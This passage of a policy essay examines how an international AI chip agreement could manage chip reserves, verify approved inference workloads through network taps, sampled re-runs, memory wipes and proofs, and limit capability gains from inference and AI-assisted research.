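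Russia has said it intends to stay within the old limits for now. In July its envoy in Geneva blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use this reserve capability, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that the two governments were not discussing a replacement.

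That changed somewhat on 19 November, when the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set no limits on weapons and no steps towards such limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### Why governments keep a hedge

The most obvious reason to keep a reserve is that the other side might cheat. At the Senate hearing, Morrison returned to a question the strategist Fred Iklé had asked during the Cold War, about what a country does after it detects a violation. A country with a reserve can respond without going to war, by matching the violator's extra warheads within weeks or months. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that without verification Russia can cheat at little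 risk while the United States keeps to the rules.

The suspected cheating, though, has been small compared with the American reserve. The State Department thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but was highly confident that Russia had not violated it on a large scale. Responding to a breach of that size would take a few dozen warheads, or perhaps a few hundred to allow for error.

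The risk of technical failure is a better argument for a large reserve. If engineers found a serious fault in one type of warhead, the military could replace it with another type from storage. The United States has particular reason to keep spares because it cannot yet make new warhead cores in quantity. A country with a working production line could manage with fewer.

The third reason is that the world may change in ways that a treaty's negotiators did not anticipate. When the United States signed New START in 2010, its planners did not face a rapid Chinese build-up. China now has about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon predicted in 2022 that China would have about 1,000 by 2030. A government with a reserve can respond without waiting for factories to produce more weapons. It may also accept a lower limit on deployed weapons if it knows it can reverse the cut, in which case the reserve makes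 additional disarmament possible.

### Why a hedge can defeat its purpose

The main objection is that each side's reserve justifies the other's. Knox describes how one country's attempt to gain an advantage provokes a response that cancels it and adds new dangers. Russia's envoy complained about the American reserve, while Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators of a "rapid Russian upload campaign". She wanted to keep the treaty's limits for another year so that the United States would not face such a campaign and China's build-up at once. She thought the extra year would not have hindered American preparations to upload.

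Secrecy about stored warheads makes the problem worse. The inspectors who checked deployed missiles had no right to count warheads in storage, so each government has to guess how many the other has, and a cautious planner will guess high. Kimball, in *Nuclear arms control and disarmament after New START*, argues that deploying more warheads would make nobody safer, and notes that it would be the first such increase in more than 35 years.

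Neither country has shown that it built its reserve only in response to the other's, and both had their own reasons to keep old warheads, including the cost and slowness of dismantling them. The objection is strongest as a prediction about what happens once one country starts uploading.

### Equal and unequal stockpiles

Suppose two countries each deploy 1,500 warheads and hold 1,000 in reserve. If one deploys its whole reserve by surprise, it leads by 2,500 to 1,500 until the other catches up. If both had destroyed their reserves, neither could have gained a quick lead, so each country would be safer, provided that the stockpiles were equal and the counts reliable.

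Warhead counts may not be reliable. If one country might have hidden 200 warheads, the other needs only 200 in reserve to cancel the advantage. As insurance against cheating, a reserve should match what a rival could plausibly have hidden, plus whatever the rival is openly allowed to keep. Better inspections would allow smaller reserves. The number of spares a country needs as insurance against technical failure depends instead on its own weapons.

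New START concealed an imbalance between the American and Russian stockpiles. By Knox's estimates, Russia had 48 more long-range warheads deployed than the United States, but if both fully uploaded their reserve warheads, the United States would have 668 more than Russia. Most of that gap would open within months, when the submarines were loaded. Russian officials can reasonably see the American reserve as an advantage, whatever its purpose.

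Destroying both reserves would still leave the countries unequal, because their factories differ in capacity. An American intelligence chief said in 2019 that Russia could process thousands of warheads a year, though the war in Ukraine may have reduced that capacity. The United States would need 23 years to make cores for 1,830 warheads at 80 a year, a rate it has not reached. It could reuse cores from Pantex instead, which gives it a strong reason to keep them. The country that produces more slowly has more to lose from destroying its reserve. For AI chips, that country would be China, according to the earlier comparison of breakout times.

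China's position on nuclear weapons shows how a much smaller power views a large reserve. The American reserve alone is three times the size of China's stockpile. President Trump said before the Shenzhen meeting that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own. That is roughly the whole American reserve. The United States could in theory offer it without withdrawing any deployed weapons, but it would then have no stored warheads to deploy in response if Russia deployed its own.

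### Reserves of chips

A chip reserve divided in proportion to present holdings, as in Plan A, would cause similar resentment, since the United States would hold ten times as much as China. Negotiators could instead limit each side's reserve to roughly the number of chips its rival might have hidden. Chips also age much faster than warheads, which last for decades with maintenance. If chips kept improving, an old reserve would gradually stop mattering and governments would want to replace it with new chips. Negotiators should decide in advance whether to allow this. If the agreement halted chip development, the reserve could remain a source of suspicion for as long as the chips worked.

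## How approved workloads would be checked

Chips in a reserve do no useful work. Under permitted use they would keep running, but inspectors would have to confirm what they were computing.

### What the chips could do

The simplest work to approve is running existing models for customers. Governments would agree on a list of models, each identified by a fixed copy of its parameters and of the software that runs it. Inspectors would check that every answer came from a model on the list. The MIRI draft also allows non-AI computing. Inspectors could check this in much the same way if operators registered their programs beforehand, but someone would have to examine each program for disguised training.

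Safety research is harder to approve. Some of it only studies finished models, for example by testing how they respond to unusual requests, and inspectors could treat it like customer service. Experiments that train or alter models are hard to tell apart from forbidden training. The MIRI draft deals with this by limiting the size of training runs.

### Recording the traffic

MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya published a detailed design for these checks in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft, and invites readers to find mistakes in it. The design assumes that the operator wants to cheat and that the inspecting state wants to steal the operator's secrets.

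Engineers would divide a data centre into units of perhaps a few hundred chips and let each unit communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. On each cable, a glass splitter would copy the light to a network tap, which would reduce each group of data packets to a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Only the hashes would leave the building. The same data always produce the same hash, but in practice nobody can work back from a hash to the data or find other data that match it.

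The hashes are commitments, meaning they fix the record without revealing it. The operator keeps the original traffic, or a way to regenerate it exactly, along with a list of what each stretch of traffic contained. If inspectors later ask for a stretch, the operator cannot substitute a more innocent version, because its hash would not match the original.

The inspecting state supplies the tap because it must be able to trust it. The operator doesn't need to trust the tap, because it can use a second splitter to compare every outgoing hash with its own calculation. The operator also re-sends the signal through its own equipment, which removes any information hidden in the timing or the light. Both sides have to trust only simple parts, such as the splitters, which they can inspect under a microscope.

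A tap records what enters and leaves a group of chips, but not what the chips do in between. As *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) acknowledges, this doesn't directly prevent hidden work, but it makes the results harder to get out. That holds only if the operator has no other way to send information, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power line. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the parts for enclosures, sensors and jammers would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster.

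Hashing the traffic fast enough looks feasible. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by Amodo Design, describes tests by this engineering company, which builds prototypes for the approach. It tested an ordinary 32-core server on a 400-gigabit-per-second link, a common speed between racks in AI data centres. The server kept up when packets held 1,500 bytes or more, but not when they were as small as 64 bytes. A specialised Nvidia network processor reached only about 162 gigabits per second.

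At this stage, each link would need roughly one server, which would take up a lot of space. Links four times as fast are also arriving this year. Amodo plans to try smaller, programmable chips called FPGAs. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that stock exchanges already use FPGA-based taps and that such devices can handle 800 gigabits or more.

The hashes also take up storage space. A full 400-gigabit link carries about 33 million 1,500-byte packets per second. With a 16-byte hash for every packet, the record would grow by 46 terabytes a day. Using one hash for every group of a thousand packets would cut that to 46 gigabytes, but inspectors would then have to request traffic in larger pieces.

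### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors would choose hashes at random and ask the operator for the traffic they were computed from. The operator would deliver that traffic, the model and the settings used to a sealed room inside the data centre. Computers in the room would confirm that the traffic matched the hashes, rerun the model on the same input and compare the answers. They would also check that the model was on the approved list, and only a short verdict would leave the room.

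Researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust for nuclear inspections, but Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The design therefore calls for at least three small clusters, one each for the operator, the inspecting state and a third party, instead of one computer that both governments trust. The clusters all receive the same data and release a verdict only if they agree. Releasing only a verdict has a nuclear precedent in CIVET, a system that analysed radiation measurements from warheads and gave inspectors a pass or fail.

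Re-running a model can give a different answer because chips round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. To reproduce the original answer exactly, the operator must record the type of chip, the model's parameters, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment during inference. Cankaya has simulated the exact arithmetic for Qwen3 4B, a small model, but has not yet optimised the simulator for speed.

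Operators can also use software that always adds numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports that this slows its training by about 5%, and DeepSeek says its own slowdown is minimal. Cankaya's method, if it works at scale, would avoid most of that slowdown.

### Why a few checks are enough

Suppose an operator with a million H100-equivalents disguises a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as approved work and spreads it over a year. As calculated earlier, the run takes up 4% of the chips' time. If inspectors pick one slice of recorded chip time at random, there is a 96% chance that it falls outside the run. The chance that *n* random slices all fall outside the run is 0.96ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 74 slices.

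Only the illicit share matters, as with the tests for fake chips. The table applies the same method to larger fleets and to a run that just reaches the MIRI draft's ceiling.

| Disguised run | Chips under inspection | Illicit share of a year's work | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 million | 4% | 74 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 40 million | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 million | 0.008% | 37,000 |
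| 10²⁴ FLOP | 40 million | 0.0002% | 1.5 million |

Even 1.5 million checks a year is only about 4,100 a day worldwide. A violator would not avoid detection by finishing a run faster. If the operator with a million chips squeezed the larger run into a month, the run would take up almost half of the chips' time that month, and five checks would probably find it.

These odds assume that every re-run exposes a false record. If only half did, inspectors would need about twice as many checks. Faulty chips and software bugs could also cause false alarms. If one honest record in 10,000 failed its check, inspectors making 4,100 checks a day would have about 150 failures to investigate each year. The governments would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate, so that a cheating operator could not dismiss every failure as a malfunction and an honest one would not be accused of cheating because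 of a bug.

### What the sealed room could leak

The operator's greatest risk is in the sealed room, where the inspecting state's own machines handle model parameters and customers' messages. The room may hold as few as three racks, so guards can watch it closely, but Cankaya thinks a leak of just a few bits could matter.

If the room leaked 1,000 bits per second, leaking a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter would take about 250 years. A 2,000-word description of a new training method is only about 12,000 bytes and would leak in about a minute and a half. Companies could therefore worry much less about losing whole models this way than about losing ideas.

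Checking only the size of each computation is one way to expose less. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) starts from the observation that inference consists of many small, separate jobs, while frontier training does not. An operator would show that its work divides into pieces, each with limited input, output and computation.

Once the model is in place, a job that reads a million tokens (words or parts of words) needs only about 2 megabytes of new input. Training on a trillion tokens needs about a million times as much. The operator could try to divide the training into small steps, but each step depends on the model's current state, which for a large model takes up 10 to 20 terabytes, at least five million times as much as the 2-megabyte input.

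Inspectors could apply such limits without reading the operator's code or seeing its models, so the re-runs could in principle take place on the operator's own machines. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their checks while doing frontier training, even with training methods designed for the purpose. If they are right, this would remove the strongest commercial objection to re-running. The limits would still need regular revision, because some legitimate work, such as generating video, moves far more data than generating text does.

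### Wiping the memory

Random checks cannot find work that never appears in the record. For instance, chips might train a model in the background and keep the result in memory until someone could retrieve it. Regular memory wipes would force that training to start again.

To wipe a machine, inspectors send it a short random number, from which it calculates enough random-looking data to fill its memory. They then ask for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allow about a millisecond for each reply. A machine that had kept something else in those locations would have to recalculate the missing data, which would take too long. Inspectors need an accurate clock and assurance that no other machine is helping, but they don't need to trust the operator's chips. The replies reveal none of the operator's secrets because the data are meaningless.

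Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, not counting its disks, would take 43 minutes. The estimate is scaled up from measurements on a smaller H200 machine and excludes the time for questions. In an earlier trial on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, the wiping program filled more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory.

Disks take much longer to fill. Amodo's one-terabyte test disk took about an hour and 35 minutes because its speed fell sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would need about 24 hours. Nobody has run that test on a full rack, and faster disks or writing to several at once might shorten the time. Disks also contain spare memory that ordinary software cannot reach. On a pessimistic reading of Amodo's figures, more than 100 terabytes of data could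 survive in a full rack. Amodo's target is less than one gigabyte.

The best solution may be to keep disks out of the monitored units and reload approved models over the network after each wipe. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would then take up about 3% of the chips' time. If the disks stayed in, even a weekly wipe would take up 14%.

Power meters could add some evidence of hidden work. But operators can change how much electricity each operation uses, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a meter alone cannot confirm that the declared work ran. Inspectors would still need to re-run samples of that work.

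### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could use one to prove that an approved model produced a particular answer, without showing anyone the model or the customer's question. Inspectors would then no longer need the sealed room, but they would still need taps to establish the record.

Proving a computation takes much longer than running it. zkLLM, a proof system built for language models, took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself should take less than half a second on the same chip, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long.

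Random sampling makes even this practical. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips, of which 100 only produce proofs and could complete about 11,000 a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's work broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet, if the computation needed for proofs grows as it has in smaller tests.

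However, zkLLM works with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so its proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one that ran. Proving the exact arithmetic is far slower, and in tests on tiny models it took over a million times as long as running the model. At that rate, 0.1% of a data centre's computing would be enough to prove only one token in a billion, and an operator could falsify hundreds of millions of tokens before a check was likely to catch one. Standard proofs also reveal the model's architecture (the number and arrangement of its layers). Programming errors in proof systems have sometimes let false statements pass.

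Zero-knowledge proofs are less mature for training than for inference. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proofs for training can work, but acknowledge that rules on training compute still depend on self-reporting because no technical check exists. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore a promising later replacement for the sealed room, but are too immature to base an early agreement on.

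### How soon the checks could be ready

Estimates range from immediately to several years, mostly because they describe different equipment.

| Measure | Estimated readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure reporting built into chips | Two to five years of development | Notes to the MIRI draft |
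| Taps and re-running | Weeks or months to install, as a design goal | Cankaya |

According to the notes to the MIRI draft, less secure versions of built-in reporting might be ready within months. More secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and manufacturers would then need time to produce the new chips. Retrofitting old chips might take one to two years if governments were already tracking them.

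Plan A relies mainly on taps and re-running, which work with existing chips and so would avoid this wait. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Most of the parts are already on sale, but nobody has combined them into a complete system and let skilled attackers try to defeat it. *Fides*, which describes an open-source prototype of a tap, reports that Amodo Design counted 17 pieces of engineering the approach needs and found work under way on only four.

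*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the result of about a week's investigation, judges that today's prototypes would probably be ineffective, partly because much of the computation in some kinds of training is inference, which would be approved. That criticism applies mainly to limits on communication between servers, and re-running samples of the work would give inspectors more information. But it is still a good reason to doubt that an untested system would work the first time against a government. One to two years of well-funded development and testing seems a reasonable guess for a system that rivals could rely on. Even that system would check inference much better than it would check safety research that trains models.

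### What could run on the first day

On the first day of an agreement, inspectors could count chips, install cameras, read power meters and interview staff, but they could not show that a running cluster was serving only approved models. Because a large data centre could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit within hours, surplus chips would have to go into storage first.

Operators could then switch them back on one unit at a time as crews fitted the equipment. Ten million surplus chips in units of 300 would make about 33,000 units. At 100 units a day, crews would finish in 11 months. If half of the chips were idle on average and rents were half of today's prices, the delay would cost about $55 billion in lost rent. Sealing the chips in their racks would make the return to work easier than crating them would, but it would also shorten the breakout time.

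Storing the surplus would still leave the chips already serving customers, about three-quarters of the stock by the earlier estimate. Governments would be reluctant to interrupt those services, so some chips would probably be allowed to run from the first day, even if inspectors weren't ready. A state planning to cheat would then use the running chips rather than the sealed ones. Crews should therefore fit taps to the largest running data centres before releasing the stored chips. Governments unwilling to accept the risk of cheating before the taps are in place would have to switch off most of the running chips too.

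## How inference can raise AI capability

Running a finished model (inference) can raise AI capability even though it leaves that model's parameters unchanged. Developers can use the model's outputs to train it further or to train other models. They can also run it for longer to get better answers, or use it for AI research. These uses undermine the assumption behind permitted use, that running a finished model is harmless, and each needs a different rule.

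### Writing attempts for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, such as programming problems. Software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts doesn't change the parameters, so it is inference, and it can take up most of the computing.

A standard rule of thumb is that a model needs about two operations per parameter to write a token and about six to train on one. If a developer trains on one attempt in ten, writing takes 20 operations for every six of training, or about 77% of the computation. Chips also run less efficiently during writing, because the model must finish each token before it starts the next. The last column assumes that they are a third as efficient as in training.

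| Attempts written for each one used in training | Writing's share of operations | Writing's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 57% | 80% |
| 10 | 77% | 91% |

Permission to run inference could therefore cover most of the computing in such a run. The developer would still need some chips for training, and would have to keep sending updated parameters to the chips that generate the attempts. A list of approved models would prevent these updates, because inspectors who re-ran a sample of the answers on the approved model would get different results.

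Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as training, and define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. That seems to cover the model's generation of attempts, but the definition should include it explicitly. If developers counted only the parameter updates and trained on one attempt in ten, they could do more than four times as much computing under the same ceiling.

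### Writing training data for other models

Developers can also use one model's output to train another. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes several ways to do this. A developer can have a strong model write many proofs or programs, keep those that pass an automatic check, and add them to the next model's training data. For essays, which have no such check, the model can edit its drafts over several rounds and keep only the best. It can also grade text written by people so the developer can discard the worst. Good text is scarce and therefore valuable. Ord cites court documents in which Meta's Llama 3 team called a pirated library of books "essential" for matching the best models.

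A large stock of chips could generate this material quickly. Ord uses round figures of a trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens for a GPT-4-level model. Generating that many tokens with a model of that size takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A million H100-equivalents would need about 14 hours at 40% of peak speed, or perhaps a few days at the lower speeds typical of inference.

Training a new model of the same size on that text would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 60 times the MIRI draft's ceiling on training, so the draft would prohibit it. Smaller models are harder to control. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft would require developers to hand over all their training code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing. Developers could use only approved techniques, including those for generating data, so inspectors could refuse text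 from a stronger model. They would not check runs below 10²² FLOP.

Unlike reinforcement learning, this use of inference needs no unusual traffic, because inference sites normally send text to customers. The important rule is therefore the one governing who may be a customer. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could, if necessary, stop countries outside the agreement from renting its chips or using its models remotely.

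In the most powerful version, a developer runs a model for longer to get better answers, trains a new model to produce those answers directly, and repeats the process many times with each new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way in 2017. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, running its neural network thousands of times as it searched for good moves, and then trained the network to predict the results of those searches. Within 72 hours it could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. It stopped improving after about 40 days.

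Ord thinks language models might improve in the same way, but the process could stall early, take too long, or work only in subjects such as mathematics, where software can check answers. Every round includes some training. Scher and colleagues count iterative self-play as part of a training run, which suggests that their ceiling applies to all the rounds combined.

### Using more computing per answer

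Developers can improve a model's answers without further training by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts and choose the best. The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how large the gain can be. On the Elo scale used to rate players, its final network scored 3,055 without searching ahead, about the level of a human professional. With search, the same network scored 5,185, far above the best human players, who are in the low 3,000s.

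For language models, Ord cites charts that OpenAI and the organisers of a reasoning test published in 2024. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics competition rose steadily with computing per question, and its successor o3 benefited from using 10,000 times as much computing as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. Current models are far stronger, but those charts still demonstrate the effect clearly. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that the effect appeared only recently because earlier models gained little from extra inference until developers trained them with reinforcement learning.

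Studies from 2021 and 2023 suggest that ten times more inference on a task often helps as much as three to ten times more training compute. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb:

effective training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

With 10,000 times the usual inference, a model trained at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's training compute. The rule assumes that the gains continue that far, but many methods reach a plateau, and getting past it takes skilled researchers. The gains are largest on tasks that take people a long time and have answers that software can check, including much of programming.

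Using this kind of capability takes a lot of computation. A model trained efficiently with 10²⁴ FLOP has roughly 90 billion parameters. If such a model's ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long, an answer that uses 10,000 times as much inference takes 10 million tokens and occupies an H100 for at least 77 minutes. A million chips could produce at most 19 million of these answers a day, compared with 190 billion ordinary ones. That is too few to serve the public but plenty for a research project.

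A list of approved models does not stop inference from raising capability, because the model is already on the list and its parameters never change. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that limits on training compute still work as a first filter but are not enough on their own. A rule could limit how much computing one customer may use on a task, but Ord points out that regulating what people do with a model is harder than regulating which models exist. He also considers setting a lower training compute limit for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, though this would make the rule more complicated.

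### AI agents that do AI research

The most important route today is AI research by AI systems. An agent that writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results is doing inference, but its findings can improve every later model.

The best evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked for eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

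They used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare how fast Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
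| Overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI still could not, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported early signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

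The index may be a poor guide to progress on messier work, because its benchmarks consist of tasks with clear answers and Anthropic's models are nearing the top scores on many of them. The 80% figure is also much less well supported than the measurement of pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the cause. Still, the finding went against expectations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

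Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the finding implies about the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. The argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of training methods. If compute grows no faster than before and progress doubles, methods must be improving two to three times as fast.
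2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing does not speed up, labour must increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic employees informally put the figure at about twelve. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the second step's assumption about computing. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI and concludes that limits on research computing therefore look more useful.

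### Limits on research computing

Kokotajlo has proposed such a limit, which would require companies to use 80% of their computing to serve customers and allow only 20% for research (Rodriguez and Cox 2026, summarizing his 80,000 Hours interview). OpenAI's split in 2025 was about even, so a company like it would lose about 60% of its research computing.

Tadepalli roughly estimates the effect using a model by Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

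| Researchers' labour | Research computing | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI help | Unchanged | 1 |
| Without AI help | Cut to 40% | 0.7 |
| Ten times as much | Unchanged | 3.5 |
| Ten times as much | Cut to 40% | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much | Cut to 6% | 1 |

On these figures, the 80/20 rule would slow research by about a third, far too little to cancel a tenfold increase in labour. Cancelling that increase would take a cut of 94%. The model probably understates the effect of very deep cuts, because it assumes that more thinking can always replace experiments.

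A limit set as a share also weakens as the stock of chips grows. The world's stock has roughly doubled this year. At that rate, a company held to 20% would regain its old amount of research computing in little more than a year. Negotiators should therefore set the limit in H100-equivalents rather than as a percentage.

The computing that AI agents use for research must also count towards the limit. Otherwise a company could run any number of AI researchers on chips it had classified as serving customers. Plan A would make this hard to detect, because it would open research clusters to outsiders but keep customers' use private. That privacy is worth protecting, but it means inspectors could not tell from the traffic alone whether a customer was writing a novel or designing a better training method.

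### What would block each route

| Route | What else it needs | Rules that would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts for reinforcement learning | Chips for training; a way to send back updated parameters | A list of approved models, each a fixed copy; training limits that count the attempts |
| Training data for other models | Chips for training; a customer who receives the text | Training limits; limits on who is served |
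| More computing per answer | Many chips per task; methods that avoid plateaus | Limits on computing per customer or task |
| AI research by agents | Human researchers, for now; computing for experiments | Bans on certain research; caps on research computing; leaving models good at AI research off the list |

The equipment that would enforce the approved list is under development, but research bans depend on people. Scher and colleagues would ban work on more efficient training methods. They say the ban would need to cover inference methods too, although the examples in the article itself cover only training and chips. They would enforce it through interviews, embedded auditors and whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because few people can do the work. The top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical.

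AI agents weaken the plan to detect forbidden projects through interviews and whistleblowers. If a small team with agents can do the work of a large one, fewer people know about a project and can report it. METR's evidence suggests that human researchers are still necessary, so these methods would work today, but they would become less reliable as agents improved.

### Whether old models are safe to run

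One counterargument is that running old, fixed models adds little risk. People have used these models for months or years, developers know roughly what they can do, and running them more often does not make them smarter. If an agreement also limited training, their output would have few dangerous uses.

The reply is sound for reinforcement learning and training data, because both need training that the agreement would forbid or inspect. It is weaker when a model uses more compute for each answer. By Ord's rule, ten times more inference compute has about the same effect as five times more training compute, which is about a year's growth in training compute at the frontier. An old model with enough chips can therefore perform like a newer one.

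Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially advance superintelligence through inference. They said it was "unclear how difficult" monitoring inference would be, and warned that it might become impossible if models kept improving. They also said that an AI able to automate much of AI development would require controls on inference as well as training. Since then, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast, probably in large part because of help from AI. That help came through inference, from models whose parameters were fixed.

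AI agents' help was valuable to Anthropic largely because the company could run large experiments and train new models on the results, which an agreement would prevent. But agents could still find better methods, and those methods would remain useful after the agents stopped running. In the earlier example, methods improved threefold a year, which cut a 15-day run to 13 hours after three years. If agents doubled the pace of improvement, methods would improve ninefold a year, and the same run would take half an hour.

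The reply therefore depends on how old the models are. Those from before October 2025 fall in METR's slower baseline period, so an agreement could reasonably let companies serve them to ordinary customers. Newer models need more caution, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from them were low.

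A model's age is only a stand-in for its ability to do research. Before approving a model, governments should test how much it speeds up AI researchers when it runs on far more computing power than a normal customer would buy. They should apply the list of approved models to companies' internal use as well as to public services, because the strongest models are often unreleased. Customers would lose access to some of the newest models and the chips would earn less, but this would still waste much less than switching the chips off.

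## Downgrading chips instead of destroying them

Downgrading would change the hardware so that a chip or cluster is bad at training but still useful for inference. Approved lists and research bans, by contrast, leave chips fully capable and control what people do with them. Downgrading is possible in principle because training and inference depend on different parts of the machine.

### What training and inference need

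Training depends most on arithmetic speed and on the links between chips. During training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the model's parameters from memory. After each step, the copies of the model must exchange updates, each about as large as the model.

Inference has two stages. The chip first reads the customer's prompt, which resembles training because it can process the whole prompt at once and its speed depends on how fast it does arithmetic. It then writes the answer, reading the model's parameters again for each token, so its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory.

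A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. When serving one customer, a chip must read all the parameters to generate each token. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most 48 tokens per second for that customer, using less than 1% of its arithmetic speed. Operators get more output from the chip by serving many customers with each reading of the parameters. On these figures, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 150 customers.

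Memory size determines how many chips a model needs. Links between racks matter much less for inference than for training, because copies of a model that serve different customers don't need to exchange data. Scher and Thiergart estimated the difference for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on groups of 128 H100s. Training would send 131 gigabytes per second in each direction between a group and the rest of the cluster, while inference would need about 85 kilobytes per second, 1.5 million times less.

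Reducing a chip's arithmetic speed or the links between racks hurts training most, while reducing memory bandwidth hurts inference most. Blocking the more precise number formats would not separate training from inference, because developers have trained large models mainly in 8-bit arithmetic, which is also popular for inference.

### Five ways to weaken a chip or cluster

**Firmware limits.** Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip. A manufacturer could issue an update that slows the chip down or, in Scher and Thiergart's example, stops it from joining a training job spread over more than 16 chips. But whoever can approve a chip's firmware can also reverse the change. For most American chips that is Nvidia, which the US government could order to restore full speed. Owners might also bypass the limit themselves, as cryptocurrency miners did with a software restriction that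 Nvidia put on its gaming cards in 2021. Scher and Thiergart estimate that firmware restrictions would take two to five years to develop, and think they could be very hard to secure on existing chips. Blocking the main calculation in training may be impossible, because it resembles other calculations that chips do.

Blowing fuses can downgrade a chip. A fuse is a microscopic link in the silicon that an electric current changes permanently. Chipmakers already blow fuses at the factory to switch off defective parts, and the chip reads them when it starts. If the fuse controls the circuits directly, undoing the change would mean repairing each chip under a microscope, which is impractical for a million chips. But if firmware reads the fuse and then applies the limit, new firmware could leave the limit out.

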